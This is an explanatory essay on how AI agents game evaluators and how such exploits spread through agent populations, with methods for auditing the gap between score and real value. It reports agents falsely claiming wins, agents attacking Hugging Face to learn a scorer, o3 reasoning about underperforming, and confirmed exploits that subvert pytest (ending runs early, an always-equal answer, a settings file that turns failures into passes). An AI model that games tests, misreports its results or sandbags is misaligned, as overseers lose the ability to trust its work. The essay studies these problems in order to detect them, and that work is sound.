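In the AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, AI agents share a group chat and work towards goals the staff set. In August 2025, the staff asked seven agents to complete as many games as possible in a week. The agent with the most impressive skills would win, according to the opening message on AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025).

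AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, the organisers' own account of the contest, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 spent one and a half of the five days writing a scoresheet and trying to share it with the other agents. The scoresheet had sensible headings but little useful data. GPT-5 spent the rest of the time playing Minesweeper, which it played badly. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* gives a more dramatic version, in which GPT-5 wandered off from the contest to make spreadsheets of who was winning.

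GPT-5's scoresheet is a clear case of tracking the ranking, and it could hardly have helped GPT-5 win. GPT-5 may have meant it as a service to the group, because the opening message promised a winner but didn't mention a scoreboard. OpenAI's o3 spent even more time on spreadsheets, but it was distracted by a search for an old one that probably never existed, which had nothing to do with the score. The organisers suggest that unfinished tasks in o3's memory were partly to blame.

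Two other agents overstated their results. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won a game of Mahjong Solitaire without matching a single pair of tiles. Claude Opus 4 said it had flagged all ten mines in Minesweeper when it had flagged four. The organisers counted no wins by any agent.

A summary on AI Digest's contest page, written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, nevertheless credits both agents with these wins and names Opus 4.1 as the likely overall winner. The summary was presumably based on the agents' own messages. Nobody used it to decide which agents to copy, but if someone had, an agent that falsely claimed a win would have come first.

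In a far more serious case, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated with the evaluation organisation METR, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the reason agents most often gave for joining in was to learn how the scorer worked.

### Do judges reward style?

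If judge models prefer impressive writing, agents that write impressively about themselves will gain copies or influence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested a simple version of this preference by giving five judge models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five clearly preferred the formatted version.

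On 30 of these pairs, four judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, which is hard to distinguish from no preference with so few pairs. The order of the answers made almost no difference, although earlier studies had treated it as an important source of bias.

Formatting is different from abstract jargon. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) is closer to AgentBazaar because it changes how research ideas are written while keeping their content fixed, and it finds that judges respond to the writing style. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a bias towards elaborate answers with unnecessary detail. It gives the hypothetical example of a judge that prefers a long, vague troubleshooting guide to a single command that would repair a network at once. This closely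 resembles the two AgentBazaar entries, but it is an illustration and not a test result.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and model judges, so replacing the judge model with a person might not have saved AgentBazaar.

This explanation fits AgentBazaar well, although Sunjun never tested Gemma on pairs of entries with the same content. It can't explain the other cases. The account of Rappterbook mentions no judge that rewarded long discussions, and no judge gave GPT-5 any points for its scoresheet.

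### Is it useful to know the score?

An agent that knows what earns points can direct its effort there, so studying the evaluator might help it survive. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) offers some support from a stage of o3's training that aimed only at capability. The paper defines "metagaming" as reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the story of a task.

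At the start of that training stage, o3 mentioned being in an alignment test in 2% of its responses to such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%, although the training had contained no alignment tests. It also reasoned more about grading in general on capability tests.

o3's reasoning about being evaluated also depended on the incentives. In one test, researchers told o3 that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform, and this reasoning increased markedly over training. It did not increase this way when they said that a low score would prevent deployment.

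Schoen and Nitishinskaya think metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward, but they observed very low rates of successful reward hacking throughout this stage, so the extra reasoning didn't visibly lead to more exploits. The study also concerns training, not the copying of agents.

Usefulness explains the Hugging Face incident better than the other cases, since the agents there were trying to learn about the scorer. It explains little about GPT-5's scoresheet, which recorded other agents' results and couldn't improve GPT-5's own. On AgentBazaar, self-evaluation tools might have helped agents anticipate their grades, but Sunjun doesn't report whether the agents that built them scored higher.

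### Habits and instructions

Rappterbook's operator thinks agents discuss things by default. But in the second trial, the agents wrote code quickly when the task was small and the instructions were clear, so any such default is easy to override. The setting also encouraged talk, because posting a comment is the easiest thing to do on a discussion site.

Behaviour in the AI Village suggests that habits differ between models. Under the same instructions, GPT-5 made a scoresheet, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and blamed most of its failures on bugs, and Claude Opus 4 spent most of its time on the puzzle game 2048. A single default shared by all language models can't explain these differences.

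GPT-5's later record suggests a lasting habit of documenting and checking work. AI Digest's *GPT-5* describes how the agent documented its work with screenshots and digital fingerprints until a staff member intervened, and GPT-5 agreed that its "evidence discipline" had become overbearing. When the staff made it the village prankster, it spent weeks checking whether its web pages had gone live. Later it issued certificates for the chapters of another agent's novels and for files that recorded earlier checks.

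The staff didn't copy or retire agents by score, so selection within the village can't explain the habit. It probably came from GPT-5's training, its memory notes or both. However, the record is a summary by another Claude model, and the summary of the games contest shows how unreliable such summaries can be.

Instructions played a large part on AgentBazaar, where Sunjun scheduled agents to spend half their time examining and improving themselves. The AI Village's contest was a reason to compare agents, though nobody asked for a scoresheet. On Rappterbook, agents did the opposite of what the written instructions said.

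No single explanation covers all the cases. In AgentBazaar, an assigned topic and a judge that rewarded style could explain the behavior even if no agent cared about its grade. An operator who sees agents talking about their scores should first check the instructions and the judge, which are easy to change. Sunjun was right to change both, but he would have learned more by changing them one at a time.

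### Fitness-seeking

The agents might also want to score well. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely, calls such motives fitness-seeking. Its *Fitness-Seekers* describes several kinds. One AI might want a high reward for its current task, and another might want the largest return on a single action. A third might want developers to deploy it, regardless of its reward. In a population that a developer copies by score, an AI with the third motive would in effect want to be copied.

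A fitness-seeker wants success for its own sake. Redwood distinguishes it from a schemer, which wants success only as a means to some long-term goal. Both differ from an AI that happens to score well because of a mix of narrower motives. Redwood also doesn't count rote habits as fitness-seeking, such as always writing the expected answer into a program to pass a faulty test.

Redwood argues that fitness-seeking is plausible because it is simple. Wanting to score well is a single goal that works across many tasks, and it doesn't require the extra reasoning that a schemer needs. But having that goal gives an AI very little information about how to score well. If it still has to learn all the skills and shortcuts for each task, the single goal may not simplify learning much, and a collection of separate habits could be just as easy to learn.

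Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that such AIs would produce what it calls Potemkin work, doing well only where someone might check. A report could therefore look thorough while its hardest parts were wrong. Redwood concedes that the same pattern could have other causes. An AI may lack skill at hard-to-check work because it received little feedback on it in training, or it may not try very hard.

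The empty prose in AgentBazaar looks like a deliberate attempt to impress, but it could equally be a habit that selection preserved. An agent whose instructions happened to favour grand language would have gained reputation without trying to.

### Separating a motive from a habit

Redwood expects that after a designer corrects the score, fitness-seekers will change their behavior quickly once they learn what the new score rewards, perhaps from a description alone. Agents with an inherited habit would keep following it until someone rewrote their instructions or selection removed them.

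This difference also suggests testing an agent by changing what it believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a version of this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

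Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't complete its task without that tool. The measure is a difference between two rates:

grader gap = broken promises when the grader rewards completion − broken promises when the grader rewards honesty

An agent acting from a fixed habit would behave the same way in both cases, so the gap between them would be near zero. A version of o3 from late in its capability training broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

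The conflict between the grader and the leaders is essential to the design. If the documents had only described what the grader rewards, a model might have followed them because it inferred that its users wanted the same thing, or because it was repeating an idea it had just read about many times. The researchers also kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

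The results have limits. Both versions of o3 predate its safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the usual rate, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general. The trend towards siding with the grader was also stronger on some tests than on others.

The method can nevertheless distinguish models that behave alike. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, points out that a model can cheat from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward. The researchers measured two models that Redwood had trained to cheat, this time on coding style. After the training, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but changed far less for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

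The reasons agents give are less reliable evidence. In tests of the two versions of o3, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In some cases, then, the model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. The finding about motives in the Hugging Face incident has the same weakness, since it relies on the reasons the agents wrote down.

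In an online discussion, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that Claude Opus obeys "an overpowering urge" and isn't trying to satisfy a user or even a careless judge. Their reason is that Opus hardly changes its behaviour when it has evidence that a different approach would work better. Another participant replies by citing the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. Both could be right, because the experiment did not test Opus.

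Nobody seems to have applied this method to a population of agents copied by score. If an operator like Sunjun had agents that write grand reports about themselves, he could run their underlying model with plain instructions. If the model writes the same kind of report, the habit probably came from its training. If only the inherited instructions produce it, the habit came from the way the population changed. The operator could then test whether selection was responsible by comparing the population with one in which agents are copied and retired at random.

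The operator could then test for a motive by training copies to believe that the judge now prefers short accounts of finished work, while the operator wants long self-assessments. Agents that switch to short accounts are following the judge. Agents that keep writing long self-assessments might be following the operator or acting from habit, so the operator would need to train a second set of copies to believe the opposite. Habit alone would produce long self-assessments in both sets.

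Redwood's other proposal is an "honest test", in which developers give an AI real control over its own reward in an isolated setting and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its current reward would do so if it believed the offer. But an AI that wants to be deployed would have reason to refuse, because taking the reward might prevent its deployment. In a population copied by score, the test would therefore be least likely to expose the agents that most want to be copied.

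## How gaming spreads from one agent to another

An exploit can spread by descent or by imitation. In descent, the developer copies a high-scoring agent, and the copy inherits the exploit. In imitation, an existing agent picks up the exploit from another agent's code, a shared memory, a plan or teaching. In AgentBazaar, for example, high-reputation agents taught their style to the rest.

Imitation can spread an exploit much faster than copying agents can. In the invented support company, an agent's line needed six rounds to fill the population of 20, even if it always scored highest. If the agents could read one another's work, and half of them adopted an exploit that another agent posted in the morning, about ten would be using it by evening, before the company had copied or retired anyone.

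Imitation also leaves no trace in records of parentage. A developer who finds an agent using an exploit can look up its descendants and delete them, but its imitators may belong to any line. Barring exploiters from becoming parents, as Vesper does, doesn't stop imitation if other agents can still read their code. In the Price equation, imitation appears in the transmission term, because an agent that enters the next round with a new habit differs from its earlier self. A developer could easily blame the rewriting model for a habit that agents had learned from one another.

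Some designers encourage agents to learn from each other. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a parent plans its child's changes from its own history alone. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group-Evolving Agents* that good discoveries then die out in isolated branches. Their system picks two parents at a time, pools their code changes, task logs and results, and lets both parents use the whole pool. An exploit could spread between branches the same way, within a single round.

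### Two evaluators and a three-part test

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Duke University, trained small models to exploit a test program and then showed those models' work to other models. They used 1,461 hard competitive-programming problems for training and 163 for the experiments on spread.

The evaluator checked whether programs passed using pytest, a common tool for testing Python code. Pytest loads any extra files that come with a program, so a submission can interfere with its own test. The study covers three such exploits. One ends the test run early while signalling success. Another returns an answer that counts as equal to anything. The third adds a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passes.

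The researchers also built a stricter evaluator, which they used only for auditing. It runs the solution in a separate process, without pytest, and compares the answers as plain text. None of the three exploits works against it.

A submission counts as a confirmed exploit only if it meets three conditions:

- a detector finds one of the three exploits in its code;
- it passes the pytest evaluator;
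- it fails the stricter evaluator.

No single condition would be enough to identify an exploit. The code for an exploit may never run, or it may accompany a correct solution that would have passed anyway. A program without an exploit could also fail the stricter evaluator for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected 400 submissions that met all three conditions and agreed that all were exploits.

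That check covers false alarms but not missed exploits. Some trained models also wrote the expected answers directly into their programs, which fools both evaluators and doesn't count as a confirmed exploit. The study's figures are therefore closer to a minimum for all gaming.

To create agents that use exploits, the researchers first trained four small models on invented documents that described the testing environment and its exploits, and called the exploits misaligned. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the pytest evaluator, and all four came to use exploits. The later experiments used two of these models as sources: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which mostly used the settings file, and Gemma-3-12B, which mostly ended the test early. The 14 recipient models had none of this training and their weights stayed fixed, so any exploits they picked up came from what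 they read.

### Learning from ten examples

The researchers told each recipient that it belonged to a team with a library of solutions that had passed the automatic grader. The recipient then saw three, five or ten of a source's passing submissions before writing its own program. The examples all came from other problems, so the recipient could copy a method but not an answer.

With ten examples from the Qwen source, confirmed exploits made up 84.9% of submissions from Claude Opus 4.7, 76.5% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.4% from Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% from GPT-5.5. Seven of the 14 recipients stayed below 1%. With only three examples, the rate was 69.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 51.5% for Opus 4.7.

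The Gemma source had much less influence. With ten of its examples, the rate was 18.6% for Opus 4.7 and 14.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues suggest that a settings file looks like ordinary testing equipment that a team might reuse, while a bare command to stop has no obvious connection to solving the problem.

No recipient's rate exceeded 2.1% when the sources had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning, so the recipients were not simply exploiting the tests on their own.

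A model with a low exploit rate may not have understood the exploit, so the rate alone doesn't show that it refused to cheat. An ordinary version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B produced exploits in only 0.6% of its submissions after seeing ten examples from a specially trained version of the same model. Lack of skill could plausibly explain that result, but it is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5.

### Feedback, memory and plans

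GPT-5.5 used exploits far more often after it had failed. In another experiment, a recipient whose program failed received the error report and could try again, for up to eight rounds of feedback. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 produced at least one confirmed exploit in 24.9% of the cases where its first program failed, compared with close to zero without feedback. The 24.9% figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 10 points across three runs.

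These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because they exclude every case in which the first program passed. Opus 4.7's rate with feedback was only 17.9%, but many of its exploits had probably passed on the first attempt and so weren't counted.

Exploits also spread through a shared memory that held the past work and test results of both source and recipient. They even spread when the sources, which had been trained only to write code, wrote plans in ordinary language for a recipient to carry out. The Qwen source told the recipient to use an exploit in about 72% of its plans, and the Gemma source did so in about 31%. In nearly a third of its plans that included an exploit, the Gemma source presented it as a legitimate step.

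The table gives the share of confirmed exploits when the Qwen source was the teacher. Recipients of a plan had one attempt at each problem.

| Recipient | Ten code examples | Shared memory | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | Not tested |
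| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

Llama-3.3-70B never copied an exploit from code but often carried one out when a plan called for it. When it could keep trying while the planner revised the plan, its exploit rate rose to 40.9%. Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tests agents only on shared code could wrongly conclude that a model like Llama is safe to use in a team. With an ordinary planner, no recipient's exploit rate exceeded 1% under any version of the procedure.

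### When an exploit keeps spreading

An exploit that spreads from a source to its readers may still die out once the source is gone. To test this, the researchers arranged six copies of an ordinary model in a chain. The first copy saw the source's passing submissions, and each of the others saw only passing submissions from the copy before it. Nobody removed exploits from the submissions.

On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. The researchers then restricted each model to problems it had solved in at most four of eight unaided attempts. On these hard problems, exploits persisted in several chains, and they became more common in the chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro coders that began with the Gemma source.

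Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues explain the difference with a propagation factor:

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it produces an exploit after seeing exactly one exploited example, and u is the chance that it passes honestly when none of the examples is exploited. R is the factor by which a small share of exploits grows or shrinks at each step.

Suppose 1% of shared submissions contain an exploit and each agent sees five submissions per attempt. In 10,000 attempts, an agent will see an exploit about 500 times. If it adopts the exploit in 5% of those cases, it will produce 25 exploited submissions. If it also solves 20% of problems honestly, it will produce about 2,000 honest passes. The exploit's share of what the next agent can see then rises from 1% to about 1.25%, so R is 5 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 1.25. If the agent instead solves 50% of problems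 honestly, it will produce about 5,000 honest passes, so the exploit's share falls to about 0.5% and R is 0.5.

Gaming spreads more easily on hard tasks, even if agents are no more willing to cheat on them. Agents share only work that passes, and few honest programs pass on hard tasks, so a larger proportion of the shared work is gamed.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Each agent sees a random sample of the previous agent's passing work.
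- Agents never invent the exploit without seeing it.
- The chance of adoption depends only on how many exploited examples an agent sees, and stays the same along the chain.
- Exploits are still rare.

The last assumption matters because an exploit with an R below 1 can still spread if it starts out common. Agents that see several exploited examples may adopt the exploit much more readily than agents that see one. In practice, u also includes every pass that the three-part test doesn't flag, such as passes by programs that have the expected answers hard-coded, so it can overstate honest success.

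The researchers compared the formula with chains of two Gemini models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, they estimated R at 3.40 when the exploited example came with comments justifying it. The 95% confidence interval was wide (1.44 to 6.34) but entirely above 1. The estimate was below 1 without such comments, as were all the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of problems and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on either set. The exploits spread in the hard-problem chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro and declined in the others, as the formula predicts.

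In a further experiment, the researchers mixed known good solutions into the submissions that Gemini 3.1 Pro coders could pass on. They calculated that exploits should stop spreading once these solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. With none added, exploits spread. At 36% they persisted, at 53% they declined, and at 69% they had disappeared from all three chains by the third coder. This is good evidence that adding good solutions limits the spread of exploits, and it suggests a remedy for teams that already have trusted solutions.

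### Selection without copying or retirement

The exploits in these chains went through something like selection, even though nobody copied or retired the agents by score. Each coder wrote its own version of the exploit, with its own comments. The evaluator removed versions that failed, and versions that persuaded the next coder led to more new versions.

Persuasive versions should spread under these conditions, and they did. Claude Opus 4.8 rated how well the comments in Gemini 3.1 Pro's exploits justified ending the test early. Justifications became more common and more persuasive along the hard-problem chains. Later coders also hid the command in otherwise normal code.

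The researchers then used the last coder in such a chain as a new source. Given ten of its examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced exploits in 83.2% of submissions, compared with 14.7% when the examples came from the original Gemma source. For Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from 15.6% to 87.1%. These increases may exaggerate the effect of the chain, because a Gemini model probably writes more convincing code than Gemma from the start. Using the first Gemini coder as the source would give a fairer comparison.

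Agents that exploit can also gain influence by being assigned work. In another experiment, an orchestrator (an agent that hands out tasks) chose one of four coders for each problem. One coder was an exploiting source and the other three were ordinary models. The orchestrator could read each coder's earlier submissions and see their pass rate, as well as labels for the coder's size and cost. Its instructions were to get as many problems as possible solved correctly without overspending.

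Several orchestrators chose the exploiting agent more often than an ordinary version of the same model with the same labels, even when the researchers removed the information about size and cost. The same four coders stayed throughout, but success brought the exploiting agent more tasks, much as it would bring an agent more descendants in a population copied by score. If agents share their work, each extra task also gives the others another exploiting program to read.

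Exploits could also reach a team's final answer and, as in the chains, did so most often when no honest program had passed the tests. An aggregator, an agent that merges several attempts into one, saw programs from an exploiting source and three ordinary coders, labelled with their test results. The results cover only problems where the source's program had passed. When none of the ordinary coders had passed, Opus 4.7 as the aggregator delivered an exploit in 42.7% of cases with the Gemma source and 23.1% with the Qwen source, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12.8% and 34.5%. When at least one ordinary coder had passed, the rate was below 1% for all 14 aggregators.

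### When the evaluator approves an exploit

A shared exploit shows an agent how to pass, and its passing result may suggest that the method is allowed. Vaid (2026) tried to separate these two influences in 17 experiments at Harvard Business School, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each programming problem included one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs and to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

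Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The difference may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems probably lead to more cheating than others. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record showed and found that one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

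The 44% rate with no example in view shows how much the wording of instructions matters. In another of the experiments, 30 of 68 lone agents with nothing to copy cheated after a single sentence told them that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. Real exploits could start in the same way, without a specially trained source.

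The pass mark made copying more likely, but agents also copied without it. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still used the working method they could see.

No honest program can pass Vaid's tasks, so u is zero and every accepted program is a cheat. This makes the tasks an extreme case for the propagation factor and may partly explain why the rates are so high. The rates probably don't apply to tasks that agents can solve.

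Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Opus 4.7 was among the most imitative models in the study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues. Newer models may be more resistant, but the two results don't establish a trend, because the recipients in that study had no instruction against exploiting the tests.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, but not whether that work had passed. One planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain the whole increase, since in a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail led 14% of agents to cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055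 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

### Habits that stay in memory

An agent that has picked up an exploit may keep using it. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record within the same conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so clearing the conversation removed most of the effect.

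*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern when models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to discover that they could exploit access to the hidden answer, but once a model had exploited it, it almost always did so again. Memory can also lead to gaming when there is no specific exploit to copy. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes agents that rely on simple rules drawn from past successes, even when those rules no longer serve the task.

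Agents can also inherit mistaken beliefs about the evaluator. According to *Interactive Alignment* (2026), agents in the Hugging Face incident accepted a wrong account of how the scorer worked that an earlier agent had left on a shared message board.

### Reviewing code before it spreads

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested two remedies on recipient agents that worked from the Qwen source's plans. One was self-review, in which the agent that wrote the program had to check whether it solved the problem or only exploited the grader, and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced exploits for every model, but most models still produced some.

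The other remedy was a separate verifier, an agent that accepts or rejects each submission. Verifiers blocked most exploits, but most verifiers accepted more of them when the researchers told them that a program had passed all its automatic tests. The exploits had faked that result, so a designer should withhold it from the verifier, or at least test whether it changes the verdicts.

The researchers also sent the verifier's objections back to the planner and coder so they could try again. Every verifier then reduced the share of problems that ended in an exploit, and several brought it to zero or close to it. Even the verifiers that let almost no exploits through rejected some genuine solutions.

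Such mistakes cost the team useful work and can also help exploits to spread. If agents share only accepted submissions, a verifier changes the propagation factor to:

R × (share of exploits accepted / share of other passes accepted)

With an R of 1.25, a verifier that accepts 10% of exploits and 80% of other passes reduces the factor to 1.25 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.16. A verifier that accepts 45% of exploits and 50% of other passes reduces it only to about 1.13. The share of exploits would still grow, because the second verifier blocks 55% of exploits but also 50% of the honest work that would dilute them.

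The calculation also assumes that agents can't see rejected exploits. Vaid tested a reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left the rejected ones in the shared record. Of the agents that then saw them, 34% cheated. Deleting rejected work from the record might prevent this, though Vaid leaves that test to future research. A team that keeps failed attempts for others to learn from would lose part of that benefit.

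Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. Repeating the warning also helped. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they had no warning, 12 when they had one, and 2 when they had two.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a brief warning in agents' standing instructions, which made them almost immune to ideas designed to spread from agent to agent, such as devotion to whales and belief in AI supremacy. Adopting those ideas did not improve an agent's test results, whereas an exploit turns a failed program into a pass, so the same warning may not work as well against exploits.

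## How designers detect that score and value have diverged

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues could count exploits because they had a second, stricter evaluator to compare with the first. A designer with only one evaluator can't tell whether rising scores come from better work or from gaming. Detecting the difference takes five steps:

1. Write down the target value before looking at any results.
2. Build an audit evaluator, a stricter or costlier check of the target value that plays no part in selection.
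3. Audit a random sample of outputs from every generation, including the work of agents about to leave the population.
4. Plot the average score and the average audited value by generation.
5. If the curves diverge, find the component of the score that is responsible.

### The written target and the audit

The target should be written precisely enough that two people who read it would usually agree on whether an output meets it. "Satisfied customers" is too vague. The invented support company could write "the customer got what we owed them and didn't have to ask again within 30 days". To check this, an auditor would read the whole exchange, look up the customer's account and phone the customer if the outcome was unclear. Writing the target down first stops the company from redefining success to match whatever its agents have become good at.

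A good audit is usually too slow or expensive to run on everything. In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval*, Nian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for a search system. A full trial of each program took five hours, so they selected programs using a 20-minute trial with a far smaller model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on grades from a cheap judge model and audited them every 20 training steps with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three judge models from different companies for the audit, which reduces the risk that one model's quirks decide the result.

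*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of agents that try to improve language models, keeps a second set of tasks hidden and uses it for scoring only after the final round. This protects the audit from gaming but doesn't show when a divergence began. A designer who stores the outputs of every generation can audit them all at the end and see how the divergence developed across generations.

### How many outputs to audit

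If a share p of all outputs are exploits, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of cases are exploits, a company that audits 59 cases at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit. This assumes that an audit always detects an exploit when there is one. If audits detect only half of the exploits, the company needs about twice as many audits for the same chance.

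| Exploits among all outputs | Share of exploits the audit recognises | Audits needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 5% | 50% | 119 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |

If none of the 59 audits finds a recognisable exploit, the company can be fairly confident that such exploits make up less than 5% of outputs, but it can't conclude that there are none.

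The sample also has to cover the whole population. Suppose one of the company's 20 agents produces only exploits, which make up 5% of all outputs. If the company audits 12 outputs from each of five randomly chosen agents, it has only a 25% chance of including the bad one. Auditing three outputs from each of the 20 agents also takes 60 audits, but always includes the bad agent.

Audits also raise false alarms. If an audit wrongly flags 2% of honest outputs, it has a 70% chance of flagging at least one of 59 honest ones. A person should therefore inspect whatever the audit flags.

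Measuring how often exploits occur takes more audits than catching one. If three of 59 audited outputs are exploits, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. The company would need about 430 audits in each of the two generations to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled from 5% to 10%.

### Reading the two curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured a typical divergence. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model (a model that scores answers) instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

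One of their methods was best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers and involves no training of the model that writes them. The gain in the large model's score follows:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

R is the gain, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β come from fitting the data. The gain is highest when d is α/(2β) and returns to zero when d is twice that. If α were 2 and β were 0.5, picking the top scorer from about 150 answers would give the largest gain, and picking it from 24 million would be no better than picking an answer at random. The researchers fitted the formula to data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000.

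*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of human feedback behind the score. It finds that the achievable gain grows roughly with √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is d², the amount of optimisation. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation no longer helps and may do harm. Doubling the achievable gain requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from 100 comparisons to 100 million. A judge trained on a fixed set of human ratings can therefore probably support only a limited amount of selection.

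Other recent measurements come from evolutionary searches. *Janus* (2026) describes a search for brighter fluorescent proteins in which a model's predictions replaced laboratory measurements. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) evolved agents for tasks such as finding scientific papers and tested the agents on data not used in the search.

| Source | Score used for optimisation | Audited value |
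|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues, evolving how the system labels documents | Rose from 52.3% to 64.4% | Rose from 85.8% to 90.6% |
| Nian and colleagues, evolving the whole system | Rose from 52.1% to 62.9% | Fell from 85.8% to 76.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, medical questions | Rose to 72% | Peaked at 31.2%, then averaged 28.2% late in training |
| *Janus* | Rose to about 5.6 | Fell to about 2.9 |
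| *Competing at Every Price Point*, finding papers | Not compared | Rose at every step, from 0.05 to 0.47 |

A rise followed by a fall is common but not inevitable. Nian and colleagues used a search method to find better document labels, which helped both the small model and the full-size one. When the same search could also change how the model was trained, it found methods that worked for the small model but not for one about a thousand times larger.

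Growth in the gap between the curves is more informative than its size, which means little by itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true quality plus a bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias. A judge that adds 10 points to every score creates a constant gap but, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, still ranks every output correctly. If the gap grows from 10 points to 25, the agents may have learned to exploit the judge.

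Some agents are copied partly because they scored well by luck, which also widens the gap between score and value. The company should therefore plot the agents' scores on new tasks given after selection.

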